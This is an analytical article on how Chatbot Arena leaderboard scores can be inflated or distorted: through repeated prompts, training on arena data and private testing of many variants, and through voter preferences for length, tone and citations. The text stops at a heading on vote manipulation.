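Cohere receives the prompts that Arena sends to its models, so Singh and colleagues could search them for repeats. They analysed 197,217 conversations with a single user message, from November 2024 to April 2025. Removing duplicates shrank the data by 20.14% on average, and by 26.5% in March. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting near-duplicates.

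The 9% figure is more useful for judging contamination. The 20% figure includes people who try the same prompt several times in one sitting, which gives a developer no time to train on it. But a developer could train a model on December's prompts before some of them reappeared in January. The share is probably higher than 9% for a large developer, because Cohere's models received only some of Arena's prompts and a larger collection would contain more matches.

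In a similar study, *How Many User Prompts are New?*, Arena's own researchers Dunlap, Lu and colleagues examined 355,575 battles from May to December 2024. They found that about 75% of each day's prompts had no similar prompt on any earlier day. They counted two prompts as similar if their embeddings had a similarity of at least 0.7, a threshold they chose after reading examples.

The duplicates came mainly from three sources, according to Arena's analysis. Greetings such as "hi" made up 2.1% of the data. Some users repeated well-known trick questions, such as how many r's there are in "strawberry", especially when a new model came out. Others put the same prompt to several pairs of models in a row. Only 65% of prompts were unique, but this rose to 80% once the researchers removed repeats by the same user on the same day.

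The two studies' results are broadly similar, but their exact figures aren't comparable. The studies used different embedding models, and Singh and colleagues counted prompts as near-duplicates only if their similarity was above 0.95. They also compared one month's prompts with another's, while Dunlap and colleagues compared each day's prompts with those from all earlier days in their data.

Neither study directly measures how many prompts were in a model's training data. Both compare arena prompts with older arena prompts, so they would miss an old textbook exercise that nobody had pasted into the arena before. Dunlap and colleagues also checked for overlap with popular benchmarks and found that under 1% of prompts matched. This is good evidence that a model gains little on Arena from having memorised MMLU or GSM-8K, but weaker evidence about riddles, homework and other material that isn't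 in a benchmark.

Repetition also matters less for some prompts than others. A model gains almost nothing from having seen "hi" before, and Arena removes the extra greetings before it calculates the ranking. But the strawberry question has a right answer that a model can memorise, so repeating it is more like leaking a test question.

### What a repeated prompt is worth

A simple calculation shows roughly how much repeated prompts could raise a score. Suppose a model wins half its battles against equally strong opponents, and its developer then trains it on last month's prompts. If 9% of this month's prompts are repeats, and the model now wins 70% of the battles that use them, its overall win rate is 0.91 × 50% + 0.09 × 70% = 51.8%. That is a gain of about 12 points on the arena scale. The table compares this with other possibilities, ignoring ties.

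| Effect of training | Overall win rate | Gain in arena score |
|---|---|---|
| Wins 70% on the 9% of prompts that repeat | 51.8% | About 12 points |
| Wins every battle on the 9% that repeat | 54.5% | 31 points |
| Wins 70% on repeats, with 25% of prompts repeating | 55.0% | 35 points |
| Wins 60% on all prompts | 60.0% | 70 points |

Improving a model slightly on every prompt raises its arena score more than winning every repeated prompt does. A developer who wants a higher score should therefore spend more effort on learning what kinds of prompts users write, and what answers they like, than on memorising particular prompts.

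But even 12 points can matter near the top of the ranking. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) note that Arena's first-ranked model had a win rate of only 58% against the 20th. This corresponds to a 56-point lead, or about three points per place, so a gain of 12 points could move a model up about four places.

### Training on arena data

Developers can get arena data in several ways. A company that runs its own model receives every prompt Arena sends to that model. Arena also publishes some data, including 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025, released with LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*.

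To find out how much this data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model. Each copy was trained on the same number of examples, about 166,000, of which 0%, 30% or 70% came from arena battles. The rest came from Cohere's own mixture of instructions, maths, code and multilingual tasks.

They tested the copies on MMLU and on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult English prompts selected from arena users' submissions. For Arena-Hard, GPT-4o compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B and chose the better one.

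| Share of arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's abstract describes the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of up to 112%. LMArena replied that this gain is not evidence of performance on the arena, because Arena-Hard is a static benchmark scored by a language model instead of human voters.

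The reply is right that the experiment doesn't measure an arena score. If human voters had agreed with GPT-4o, the gain would have been worth about 200 points, but Singh and colleagues didn't test that. They point out that Arena-Hard's rankings correlate 98.6% with Arena's, but that correlation comes from comparing existing models and may not hold for one trained on arena data. GPT-4o may also rate the new answers higher for qualities that people don't value.

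Still, some of the gain would probably carry over. The test prompts came from arena users, and the model improved a great deal with no attempt to find the best settings. A battle record contains other models' answers as well as the user's prompt, so the Cohere model may have learned from both better answers and typical prompts. The experiment doesn't separate these effects.

The first 30% of arena data added 19 percentage points, and the next 40% added only 7. A developer may therefore get most of the benefit without an enormous amount of arena data, which weakens the paper's argument that the largest companies gain a decisive advantage from having more of it.

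Singh and colleagues see the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the model overfitted, meaning it learned to do well on the arena without becoming more useful in general. But MMLU mainly tests knowledge, and a model can get better at answering people's requests without learning new facts. A better check would be to test the model on open-ended prompts from people who don't use the arena.

Whether training for the arena is a problem depends on how well its prompts represent other uses. They differ from many companies' needs in some ways. Arena limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which ruled out many long documents, and software developers are overrepresented among its users. In one set of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer.

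The mix of prompts also changes. The share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and the share in Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. A developer with recent prompts could see this shift and add more Russian training data. That would raise the model's arena score even if no prompts were repeated, but would also make the model more useful to Russian speakers.

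### Choosing the best of many versions

A developer can also gain by testing several private variants (unreleased versions of a model under aliases) and publishing only the best. Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 to find out how common this was. They asked each anonymous model who had trained it, then voted for a tie to avoid affecting the ranking.

The researchers attributed 27 private variants on the main arena to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Meta had another 16 on the arena for models that can interpret images. These numbers are approximate because they rely on the models' own answers about who made them, which can be wrong. For example, Arena's own experimental systems, which pass each prompt to another company's model, identified themselves as ChatGPT or as a Google model. The researchers couldn't identify the makers of another 14 models.

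Testing many variants raises the best score even if all of them are identical. A model's measured score is its true score plus a random error. For n votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is about

σ = 347/√n

which is 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. If a developer tests N identical variants and keeps the highest score, the expected gain is σ multiplied by the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. That average is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27. With 3,000 votes each, the best of 27 identical variants would therefore score about 13 points too high.

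In practice, variants differ in their true scores. If those scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a figure Singh and colleagues use as an example, the highest-scoring variant probably has an above-average true score and a measured score raised further by chance. The table shows these two effects separately, again with 3,000 votes per variant.

| Variants tested | Identical variants: gain from luck | Different variants: gain from a better model | Different variants: gain from luck |
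|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 points | 11 points | 1 point |
| 10 | 10 points | 29 points | 3 points |
| 27 | 13 points | 38 points | 4 points |
| 50 | 14 points | 43 points | 4 points |

This explains much of the disagreement between the paper and LMArena. LMArena estimated that 50 tests with 3,000 votes would add about 11 points, and argued that any larger gain must come from a better model. The paper's appendix gives a gain of 17.7 points for 50 identical variants, using an approximation that is somewhat too high. The two estimates of the effect of luck are therefore fairly close.

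Singh and colleagues disagree with LMArena more about whether the rest of the gain is fair. LMArena says that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues object that a developer who tests 27 variants can beat a rival that submits only one, even if the rival's models are better on average. Both can be right, because the chosen variant does please arena voters more, but its lead over the rival partly reflects how many variants each company tested. The chosen variant may also be worse than the rejected ones at things the arena doesn't measure.

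The paper's simulation is a poor guide to the size of the effect. Even in the revised version, testing 10 variants adds about 100 points according to a summary box, but testing 20 adds only about 50 according to the main text and the appendix. LMArena also objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily, and the spread largely determines the result. By the formula above, a gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies a standard deviation of about 27 points, while a gain of 100 from 10 implies about 65.

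### Two copies of the same model

Singh and colleagues also tried this on the arena itself. In March 2025 they submitted two copies of a small Cohere model, Aya Vision 8B, without telling the organisers they were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

LMArena replied that the scores agreed within their margins of error, and complained that the paper had left those margins out. The revised version gives margins of about 21 points in each direction for both copies, so the intervals overlap by more than half their width. Two identical models with margins of that size would differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is not surprising.

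The result is therefore not evidence of a fault in how Arena calculates scores, but it does show how a second try can help. If a developer keeps the better of two identical copies, its score will be about 6 points too high on average. This matters more if people read the ranking without the intervals, because Arena's raw ranks have no ties, and a lucky score can raise a model's rank even if its interval overlaps with its rivals'.

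In a second test, the researchers submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya Vision 32B. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Their intervals overlap only slightly, and such a gap would be fairly unlikely if the versions were equally good. Cohere had considered both strong candidates for release, so arena votes could plausibly have helped it choose between them.

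### Does the advantage last?

The gain from luck fades as new people vote. If a variant has n votes when the developer chooses it and later gets m more, and Arena pools them all, the remaining gain is the original gain times n/(n + m). A 13-point gain at 3,000 votes would fall to 6.5 points at 6,000 total votes and to 1.3 points at 30,000. The gain from choosing a better variant doesn't fade, because new voters will like it too.

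Luck still matters in the first weeks after a release, when a model has few votes and the most publicity. LMArena previously listed a pre-tested model once it had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. In its reply, LMArena promised to label such scores "provisional" until the model had 2,000 votes from after release, but only if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. A model that had 2,000 votes before release would keep half of its lucky gain when it lost the label.

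The number of variants can overstate how many separate chances a developer has. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, point out that variants of the same model tend to get the same benchmark questions wrong, so their scores rise and fall together. They calculate that testing 27 variants requires the same statistical correction as testing 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the variants are.

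A single model's lead over a rival must exceed about 1.6 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. The threshold rises to 2.3 for the best of 5 independently tested variants and about 2.8 for the best of 19. Variants' scores are probably closer to independent in an arena than on a fixed benchmark, because each variant gets its own prompts and voters.

Yang and Chen also found that many small differences in rank mean little even without hidden testing. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which uses fixed benchmarks, the higher model's lead wasn't statistically significant in 391 of the 394 pairs of neighbouring models they examined.

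Hays and colleagues studied a related tactic, openly submitting several copies of a model. They proved that this can improve a developer's chance of coming first even if voters behave exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, because each copy is another chance to come first. Each copy also changes the competition that every other model faces, but this effect is small when there are many votes. In simulations based on Arena data, one or a few copies could substantially improve some models' ranks.

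As a remedy, they propose asking each developer to rank its own models. If the votes put two of them in the opposite order, both receive the lower score. Cohere would have had to list one of its two Aya Vision copies first without any reason to prefer it. Listing the copy that scored 1,069 first would have left both scores unchanged, while listing the other first would have given both 1,052. Either way, the copy listed first keeps its own score, so the extra copy gives the developer no second chance to reach the top.

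This wouldn't solve the problem of private testing, because Hays and colleagues assume that every submitted model becomes public. A developer that tests privately can discard the versions that happened to score low without publishing their scores.

### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known dispute over private testing involved Meta, which released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Meta tested 27 variants and that one model then ranked second on the public leaderboard.

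The model in second place was an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had customised for conversation, not the version people could download. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and it changed its own policies. When LMArena added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, it entered in 32nd place.

Luck can't explain such a large difference. At about three points per place, 30 places is about 90 points, whereas a developer could expect to gain only about 13 by choosing the highest-scoring of 27 identical variants. Voters must have liked the customised version's answers much more, so the episode is better evidence that developers can tune a model for the arena than that they can win by chance.

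A leaderboard entry may also not be the model people can use. The score that Meta publicised belonged to a different model from the one it released, whereas a contaminated benchmark score at least belongs to the released model. Singh and colleagues argue that Arena's rules at the time didn't guarantee that the tested and released models would match.

### Who receives the prompts

Developers who test private variants get data as well as scores, since each variant receives its own share of prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had received 29.7% combined. Another 41 fully open-source models had received 8.9%.

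LMArena disputed an earlier version of these figures. It said that open models accounted for 40.9% of the total and that the paper got 8.8% by leaving out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. The paper's current figures for open-weight and open-source models add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure, and the smaller figure covers only open-source models.

Some of the imbalance comes from how often Arena shows each model. In the battles that Singh and colleagues collected, the most frequently shown models from OpenAI and Google each peaked at 34% of a day's battles, while Reka's peaked at 3.3%. OpenAI's peak comes from 100 battles on 28 February 2025, when GPT-4.5 had just come out. LMArena says it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give users a better experience.

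That policy is reasonable for a website, but it conflicts with the aim of ranking models as efficiently as possible. Chiang and colleagues proposed choosing the pairs of models whose results were most uncertain, and Singh and colleagues found no sign that Arena was still doing this.

A developer's access to arena prompts also depends on who hosts its model. A developer that serves its own model sees every prompt sent to the model. If another company hosts it, the developer has to rely on public data or ask Arena for a sample, which under the policy covers 20% of the battles involving that model.

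LMArena denies favouring large companies. It said its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the system could handle. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Cohere's paper says the company's private variants were part of the study and that it had never tested any before.

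The practice is hard to call secret because the policy was public. But a small lab may not have known it could test many variants at once, and Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs. Whether or not everyone had the same opportunity, Arena published results only for publicly available models, which let developers keep their weaker scores hidden.

The paper has no direct evidence that OpenAI or Google trained on arena prompts, although it describes this as likely. The figures on data access therefore measure only the opportunity to train for the arena. The Arena-Hard experiment suggests that this opportunity is valuable.

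### Models that stop competing

Arena can't keep every old model in its battles, but removing models can affect the ranking of the rest. Singh and colleagues counted 205 of the 243 public models as "silently deprecated" because they appeared in an average of 10 or fewer battles between March and April 2025. Arena's code officially listed only 47 as retired. The two groups add up to more than 243, so they must overlap, and Arena probably retired fewer than 205 models without notice.

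About 88% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source ones were inactive or officially retired, compared with 80% of proprietary models. The comparison doesn't account for age or quality, which may explain some of the difference.

Retiring models matters because the mix of prompts changes over time. A retired model that was poor at Russian when few prompts were in Russian, or good at code before coding prompts became common, keeps a score based on the old mix. The Bradley–Terry model treats those old battles as if they were comparable with new ones.

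Singh and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation of four models and two kinds of task. Model D beat model C in only 30% of battles on the first task but 90% on the second. Early battles were mostly on the first task, and later ones shifted to the second. Retiring D halfway through kept its strength on the second task out of the ranking and changed the final order of all four models.

The simulation shows that retirement can distort a ranking, but not how much it has distorted Arena's. The researchers chose large differences between the tasks, whereas in practice a model that does well on one kind of prompt usually does fairly well on others. A second simulation shows that scores become unreliable if the models split into groups that are never compared with each other, but the paper doesn't show that this has happened on Arena.

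### New rules and paying customers

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish the scores of all private variants, cap the number each developer can test at once (at three, for example), retire open and proprietary models at equal rates, choose battles more fairly, and list every retired model. LMArena agreed to label retired models and to state explicitly that every developer could test multiple variants. Apart from the "provisional" label, it didn't promise in its reply to limit private testing or publish the discarded scores.

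Some of the information has since become easier to find, as Arena's changelog directs readers to public updates on GitHub for retired models. But private testing continued. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on the arena under the codename "summit" before releasing it.

Arena now also sells this kind of feedback. In September 2025 it launched AI Evaluations, a service that uses its community's votes to give developers and other companies detailed analyses of how models perform. HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that Arena had annualised revenue of $30 million in January 2026, when it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. Its valuation had nearly doubled by October, when Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led the next investment.

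Some of Arena's customers are labs whose models it ranks, so the company has a financial reason to keep them satisfied. That isn't evidence that it changes their scores, which would put its whole business at risk. A more immediate concern is that the service can help a lab learn what arena voters prefer before it releases a model. The lab could then fix real weaknesses, or raise its arena score in ways that matter little to anyone else.

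## What do voters reward besides correct answers?

Training a model to please arena voters improves it only if voters reward the right things. Voters may not know the correct answer, and the site doesn't check the models' answers for them. A vote records which of two answers one person preferred, so it can depend on accuracy, length, tone or a guess.

Some of these influences are errors and others are real preferences. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the voter would stand by the vote after checking both answers. Someone who chose a wrong tax calculation probably wouldn't, but someone who chose the shorter of two correct explanations probably would. Random errors by individual voters pull every win rate towards 50%, which narrows the gaps between models, whereas an error that most voters share can put the wrong model first.

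### How often voters agree with experts

The main evidence in favour of arena votes comes from Chiang and colleagues, who asked experts (graduate students at Berkeley) to judge some of the same battles. These paired GPT-4 Turbo with either Llama 2 13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo, apparently with 160 battles for each pairing. The experts didn't know which model had written which answer, and they spent three to five minutes on each battle, checking facts with a search engine.

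The table shows how often the judges agreed. The figures in brackets show how often they would agree by chance, if each picked GPT-4 Turbo at their usual rate without reading the answers. For example, the crowd picked it over Llama 81.2% of the time and the first expert did so 89.4% of the time, so they would agree on 0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 = 75% of battles, ignoring ties.

| Judges | GPT-4 Turbo against Llama 2 13B | GPT-4 Turbo against GPT-3.5 Turbo |
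|---|---|---|
| Crowd and expert 1 | 72.8% (75%) | 73.8% (67%) |
| Crowd and expert 2 | 77.8% (73%) | 83.1% (71%) |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% (79%) | 79.4% (76%) |

Chiang and colleagues consider these agreement rates high. They attribute most of the disagreement between experts to prompts with no definite answer, and most of the remaining gap between experts and the crowd to voters who missed factual errors. But GPT-4 Turbo was so much better than its opponents that even careless judges would often have agreed. The study is good evidence that a crowd can identify a much stronger model, but weaker evidence that voters judge individual answers well.

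All the judges ranked GPT-4 Turbo above Llama, but the crowd's errors narrowed the gap. The crowd's 81.2% win rate for GPT-4 Turbo corresponds to a lead of about 254 points on the arena scale, while the experts' rates of 86.9% and 89.4% correspond to 329 and 370.

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) did a similar check on votes about models that search the web. Three experts judged 100 battles and agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% for random voting. Miroyan and colleagues don't treat every disagreement as a mistake, because only the person who wrote a prompt knows what they wanted from it. Arena votes therefore have an advantage over expert judgements of other people's questions.

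It is less of an advantage in maths, where the right answer doesn't depend on what the user wanted. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 votes from April to July 2025, including 2,143 on maths problems with a definite answer. They had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash mark the answers, and kept only the battles on which the two models agreed.

In 23% of these battles, one answer was right and the other wrong. Voters picked the right answer in 74% of those. The other 26% may include ties as well as votes for the wrong answer. Voters' mistakes tended to involve complex formulas or precise calculations, such as discounts, taxes and square roots.

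In another 67% of the battles, both answers were correct, but voters still picked a winner 56% of the time. By these figures, votes for the only correct answer made up about 17% of all the battles, and votes between two correct answers made up about 38%. So even in maths, most votes for a correct answer were based on something other than correctness.

Those votes aren't necessarily errors, since one correct explanation can be clearer than another. But some votes seem arbitrary. In over 1,000 battles the prompt was only a greeting, such as "hi there", and voters picked a winner in 79% of them.

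### Length and formatting

Voters tend to prefer longer answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction called style control, which adds differences in style to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ξ_A − ξ_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …))

Here ξ is a model's strength, as before. Each z is a difference in style between the two answers, and each γ is the weight voters give it. The four features are length, headings, bold text and lists. For each one, the difference is

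z = normalised (feature_A − feature_B) / (feature_A + feature_B)

Dividing the difference in length by the combined length makes it proportional. Before normalisation, a 20-token difference is 2% (20/1,020) for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, and 33% (20/60) for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

The regression estimates the models' strengths and the style weights together. It can separate them because the same model writes longer answers in some battles than in others. If the longer answer wins more often than the two models' strengths would predict, the regression attributes the extra wins to length.

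Length had a weight of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit of z is one standard deviation, as is usual in normalisation, an answer that is longer by that amount would beat an equally good one about 56% of the time. That adds about 43 points on the arena scale, compared with about 5 for the same advantage in lists.

The correction changed some models' ranks considerably:

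| Model | Original rank | Controlling for length | Controlling for formatting | Controlling for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The top two models kept their places. Long, heavily formatted answers had apparently raised the ranks of smaller models such as GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini.

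Style control doesn't show whether voters like length itself or something that comes with it. LMSYS points out that a model working through a problem step by step writes a longer answer and is also more likely to get it right. The regression may then attribute wins to length when they came from better reasoning, and so penalise the model unfairly. Style control also can't correct for unmeasured features, such as humour. LMSYS proposed randomised trials to separate these effects.

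Some of the preference for length appears to be real. In Search Arena, the weight on length was 0.334 overall but only 0.156 for simple factual questions, so voters favoured long answers less when a short one would do. *SciArena* (2025) reports a weight of 0.141 for questions about the scientific literature. In Jung and colleagues' maths battles where both answers were correct, about half of the winning answers were notably concise and about half notably detailed.

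On the other hand, a voter who can't judge the content may treat length as a sign of effort or expertise. Wu and Aji tested this in *Style Over Substance* with deliberately flawed answers. Their judges, who included crowd workers, experts and language models, rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Because the researchers planted the flaws, this is better evidence of misjudgement than a correlation in arena votes.

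The raw score estimates which model's answers voters prefer as written, while the style-controlled score estimates which they would prefer if the answers were equally long and similarly formatted. The controlled score is more useful to a company that will tell the model how to format its answers anyway. The effects of style also vary by task. Arena noticed this a few weeks after launching its search leaderboard in August 2025, and made scores without style control the default there while it studied the difference.

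### Tone and agreeableness

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) extended style control to tone, using Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort answers into five categories from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers, which were enthusiastic or highly encouraging, beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

That win rate exaggerates the effect of tone because it doesn't account for which models wrote the cheerful answers or how long the answers were. The regression accounts for both, and its weights for tone were between −0.043 and 0.029, compared with 0.238 for length. Emojis made almost no difference. Even so, Grok 3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking after the correction, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose.

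Voters probably do prefer friendly answers, since people who use a chatbot every day may want it to be pleasant. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time. The researchers suggest that some users had asked the model to insult them, in which case those voters were rewarding it for following instructions.

Agreeableness is more worrying when a model endorses a user's mistake. A voter who believes a wrong argument may prefer the model that praises it, and would probably regret the vote after learning the truth. The tone study doesn't measure this, because a model can correct someone warmly or agree with them neutrally. Its results make such votes plausible but don't show how common they are.

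### Citations that don't support the claim

Miroyan and colleagues found that voters favoured answers with more citations, based on 12,652 votes on 13 models from March to May 2025. When they added the number of citations to the Bradley–Terry model, in the same way as style control, it had a positive weight of 0.209. Citations should help readers check an answer, but they can also make a wrong answer look reliable.

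They then examined whether the citations supported the text, using about 800 conversations:

1. A language model split each answer into claims and matched each claim with its citation.
2. It read the cited web page and decided whether the page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant.
3. The researchers counted the citations of each kind and added the counts to the regression.

Supporting citations had a weight of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273. Voters seem to have rewarded citations almost equally whether or not they supported the claim. This was probably a mistake by the voters, since few people would want an irrelevant source if they had opened it. However, the result is only a correlation, and answers with more irrelevant citations may also have been more thorough in other ways.

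Voters' preferences for some kinds of source over others are easier to defend. They tended to favour answers that cited technology sites, blogs and social media, and to vote against those that cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues read some of the losing answers and found that the cited Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or out of date. One user, for example, had asked about sports news, for which a news site is a better source.

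Other studies disagree about citations. *OmniScientist* (2025) reports that the number of citations had an almost decisive effect on votes about literature reviews, even when answers barely discussed their sources. But *SciArena* found that its voters clearly preferred citations that were relevant and matched the right claim. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) analysed votes from SciArena and another set of research questions, and found that people preferred fewer but more varied citations. Voters on the other set also penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list.

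Voters who know a field may be more likely to notice a bad citation, which would explain part of the difference. If so, the same feature can be a source of error on a general arena and a sign of quality on a specialised one.

### Who votes, and what they ask

Even if every voter judged perfectly, the ranking would reflect what these voters want. Chiang and colleagues expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models. According to LMArena, slightly more than half of the conversations were in English by mid-2025. Search Arena's 11,650 users came from 136 countries, and 58.3% of their prompts were in English, 11.8% in Russian and 7% in Chinese.

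Jung and colleagues classified about 30% of the 2025 prompts as programming or software development. The mix of prompts affects the ranking. None of the eight Claude models in the data ranked in the overall top 20, but three ranked in the top five for data processing and analysis, where precision matters more.

Difficult professional questions are less common. In November 2025, Arena introduced a leaderboard for expert-level prompts and eight for occupational fields such as law and medicine. Expert-level prompts made up only 5.5% of the total. The categories classify prompts, not voters, so a vote on a medical question may come from a doctor or a patient, and the two may ask quite different questions. Scale Labs, part of a company that runs a rival arena, looked at prompts that professionals wrote in their own field and classified 61.2% of those from medical professionals and 50.7% of those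 from legal professionals as highly difficult.

Most arena conversations are also short. In LMArena's 2025 data, about 18% of conversations had more than one turn before the first vote, and about 13% of prompts were long. A vote after one exchange can't show whether a model would still follow the user's instructions an hour later.

The ranking changes further into a conversation. Since May 2025, users have been able to continue a conversation after voting, with a new pair of models that receive the winning answer as context. When LMArena included these later votes, all the Gemini models' scores fell, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results declined less when the previous answer came from another Gemini model, so part of the reason may be that models continue their own family's answers more easily.

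A programmer who votes for the better code is expressing a real preference, and a ranking dominated by such votes is useful to other programmers. But a hospital or a school would be mistaken to assume that the ranking reflects its own needs. Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets people choose which kinds of prompt to count and then recalculates the ranking.

Reweighting is harder to justify for political questions, where the result may depend on the voters' own views. Jung and colleagues found 81 decisive battles about political or historical disputes in which one answer took a side and the other presented several views. The answer that took a side won 54% of them, which, with so few battles, is consistent with voters having no preference.

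### Rising standards

Voters can also become harder to please. Chen, Zheng and Zhu studied this in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), using Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only battles between "frozen" models, meaning dated versions that companies promise not to change and open models with fixed parameters. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs drawn from 106 models.

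They measured how often voters chose "both are bad", comparing each pair only with itself over time:

Probability of "both are bad" = α_pair + β × months since May 2023

The term α_pair accounts for how good the two models are, so β measures how verdicts on the same pair changed. The estimate of β was 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18. On average, "both are bad" made up 17.1% of votes. In 2024 alone, its share rose by 1.91 points a month. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 for a direct comparison. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

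The models hadn't changed, but users might have started asking harder questions, or the site's design might have encouraged harsher votes. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis in 28 ways, and the estimate was positive every time. The table shows some of these checks, along with separate analyses of individual voters.

| Votes compared | Rise in "both are bad" votes, points a month |
|---|---|
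| All frozen pairs | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for the prompt's language, subject, difficulty and length | 1.57 |
| Easy English prompts with a single turn | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | 1.41 |
| Only within periods when the battle page didn't change | 1.03 |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 |
| Same voter judging the same pair at least a month apart | 2.30 |
| Each voter's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

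The last three rows suggest that the voters changed. Individuals became harsher, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than newcomers in 2023. Seeing a strong model in one battle didn't make people harsher in the next, so the change seems to have been gradual. Most likely, people got used to better AI. The average model in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against the average model from May 2023, yet voters rejected both answers about as often at the end (20.6%) as at the start (19.4%).

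The data don't prove this explanation. The log contains no text, so the researchers couldn't compare votes on identical prompts. It also identifies voters by their network address, which several people may share. Voters may have become better at spotting flaws rather than more demanding. The average strength of the models rose almost in a straight line over the period, which makes its effect hard to separate from anything else that was changing steadily.

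### Why the ranking survived

Voters became harsher without changing which model they preferred. In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes had a trend of 0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13. (It had fallen during 2023, when there were far fewer votes.)

Chen, Zheng and Zhu use a simple model to explain the difference between an absolute judgement, which compares an answer with the voter's own standard, and a relative judgement, which compares two answers with each other. Suppose a voter sees one answer as worth 6 out of 10 and the other as worth 4. If the voter accepts anything worth at least 5, the first answer wins. If the standard rises to 7, the voter chooses "both are bad", but still rates the first answer higher because the new standard applies equally to both.

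This doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. A higher standard removes some battles from the decisive votes, and if the stronger model had won an unusually large share of those battles, its share of the remaining decisive votes would fall. The flat trend in 2024 shows no noticeable fall across the pairs as a whole, though changes in individual pairs could have cancelled out.

The gaps between scores can still shrink. In their own ratings, Chen, Zheng and Zhu counted each "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model. Suppose the stronger model wins two-thirds of the votes that pick a winner, and harsher voting cuts their share of all votes from 70% to 56%. The model's overall score then drops from 61.7% to 59.3%, and its lead falls from about 83 rating points to 66.

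Absolute ratings need a correction, which unchanged models can provide. Suppose the share of "both are bad" votes in one model's battles rises from 15% to 22%, which could suggest that the model got worse. If the share also rose by 6 points in battles between other pairs of unchanged models, only 1 point of the increase is specific to this model.

The researchers tested this on 18 frozen models. "Both are bad" votes rose significantly for 17 of them, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. After the researchers subtracted the monthly changes in pairs that didn't include the model, the average rise was 0.19 points. The method works only if the site keeps some unchanged models in its battles, so retiring old models makes it harder to tell whether a newer one has declined.

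Voters' higher standards make an unchanged model look worse, so they are a source of error if the aim is to find out whether the model has changed. If the aim is to find out whether people are satisfied today, those standards reflect a real preference, since someone who now expects more is entitled to reject an answer that would have pleased them a year earlier. Chen, Zheng and Zhu therefore recommend publishing both the raw and corrected figures.

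## How easily can votes or a few changes shift the ranking?

A few votes can decide which model comes first in an arena ranking, even if every voter is honest. People can also shift the ranking on purpose, by voting dishonestly, entering extra models or choosing prompts that suit a model they favour. How far they could move a model depends on how many votes the site has and how well it screens them.

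### Two votes out of 57,477

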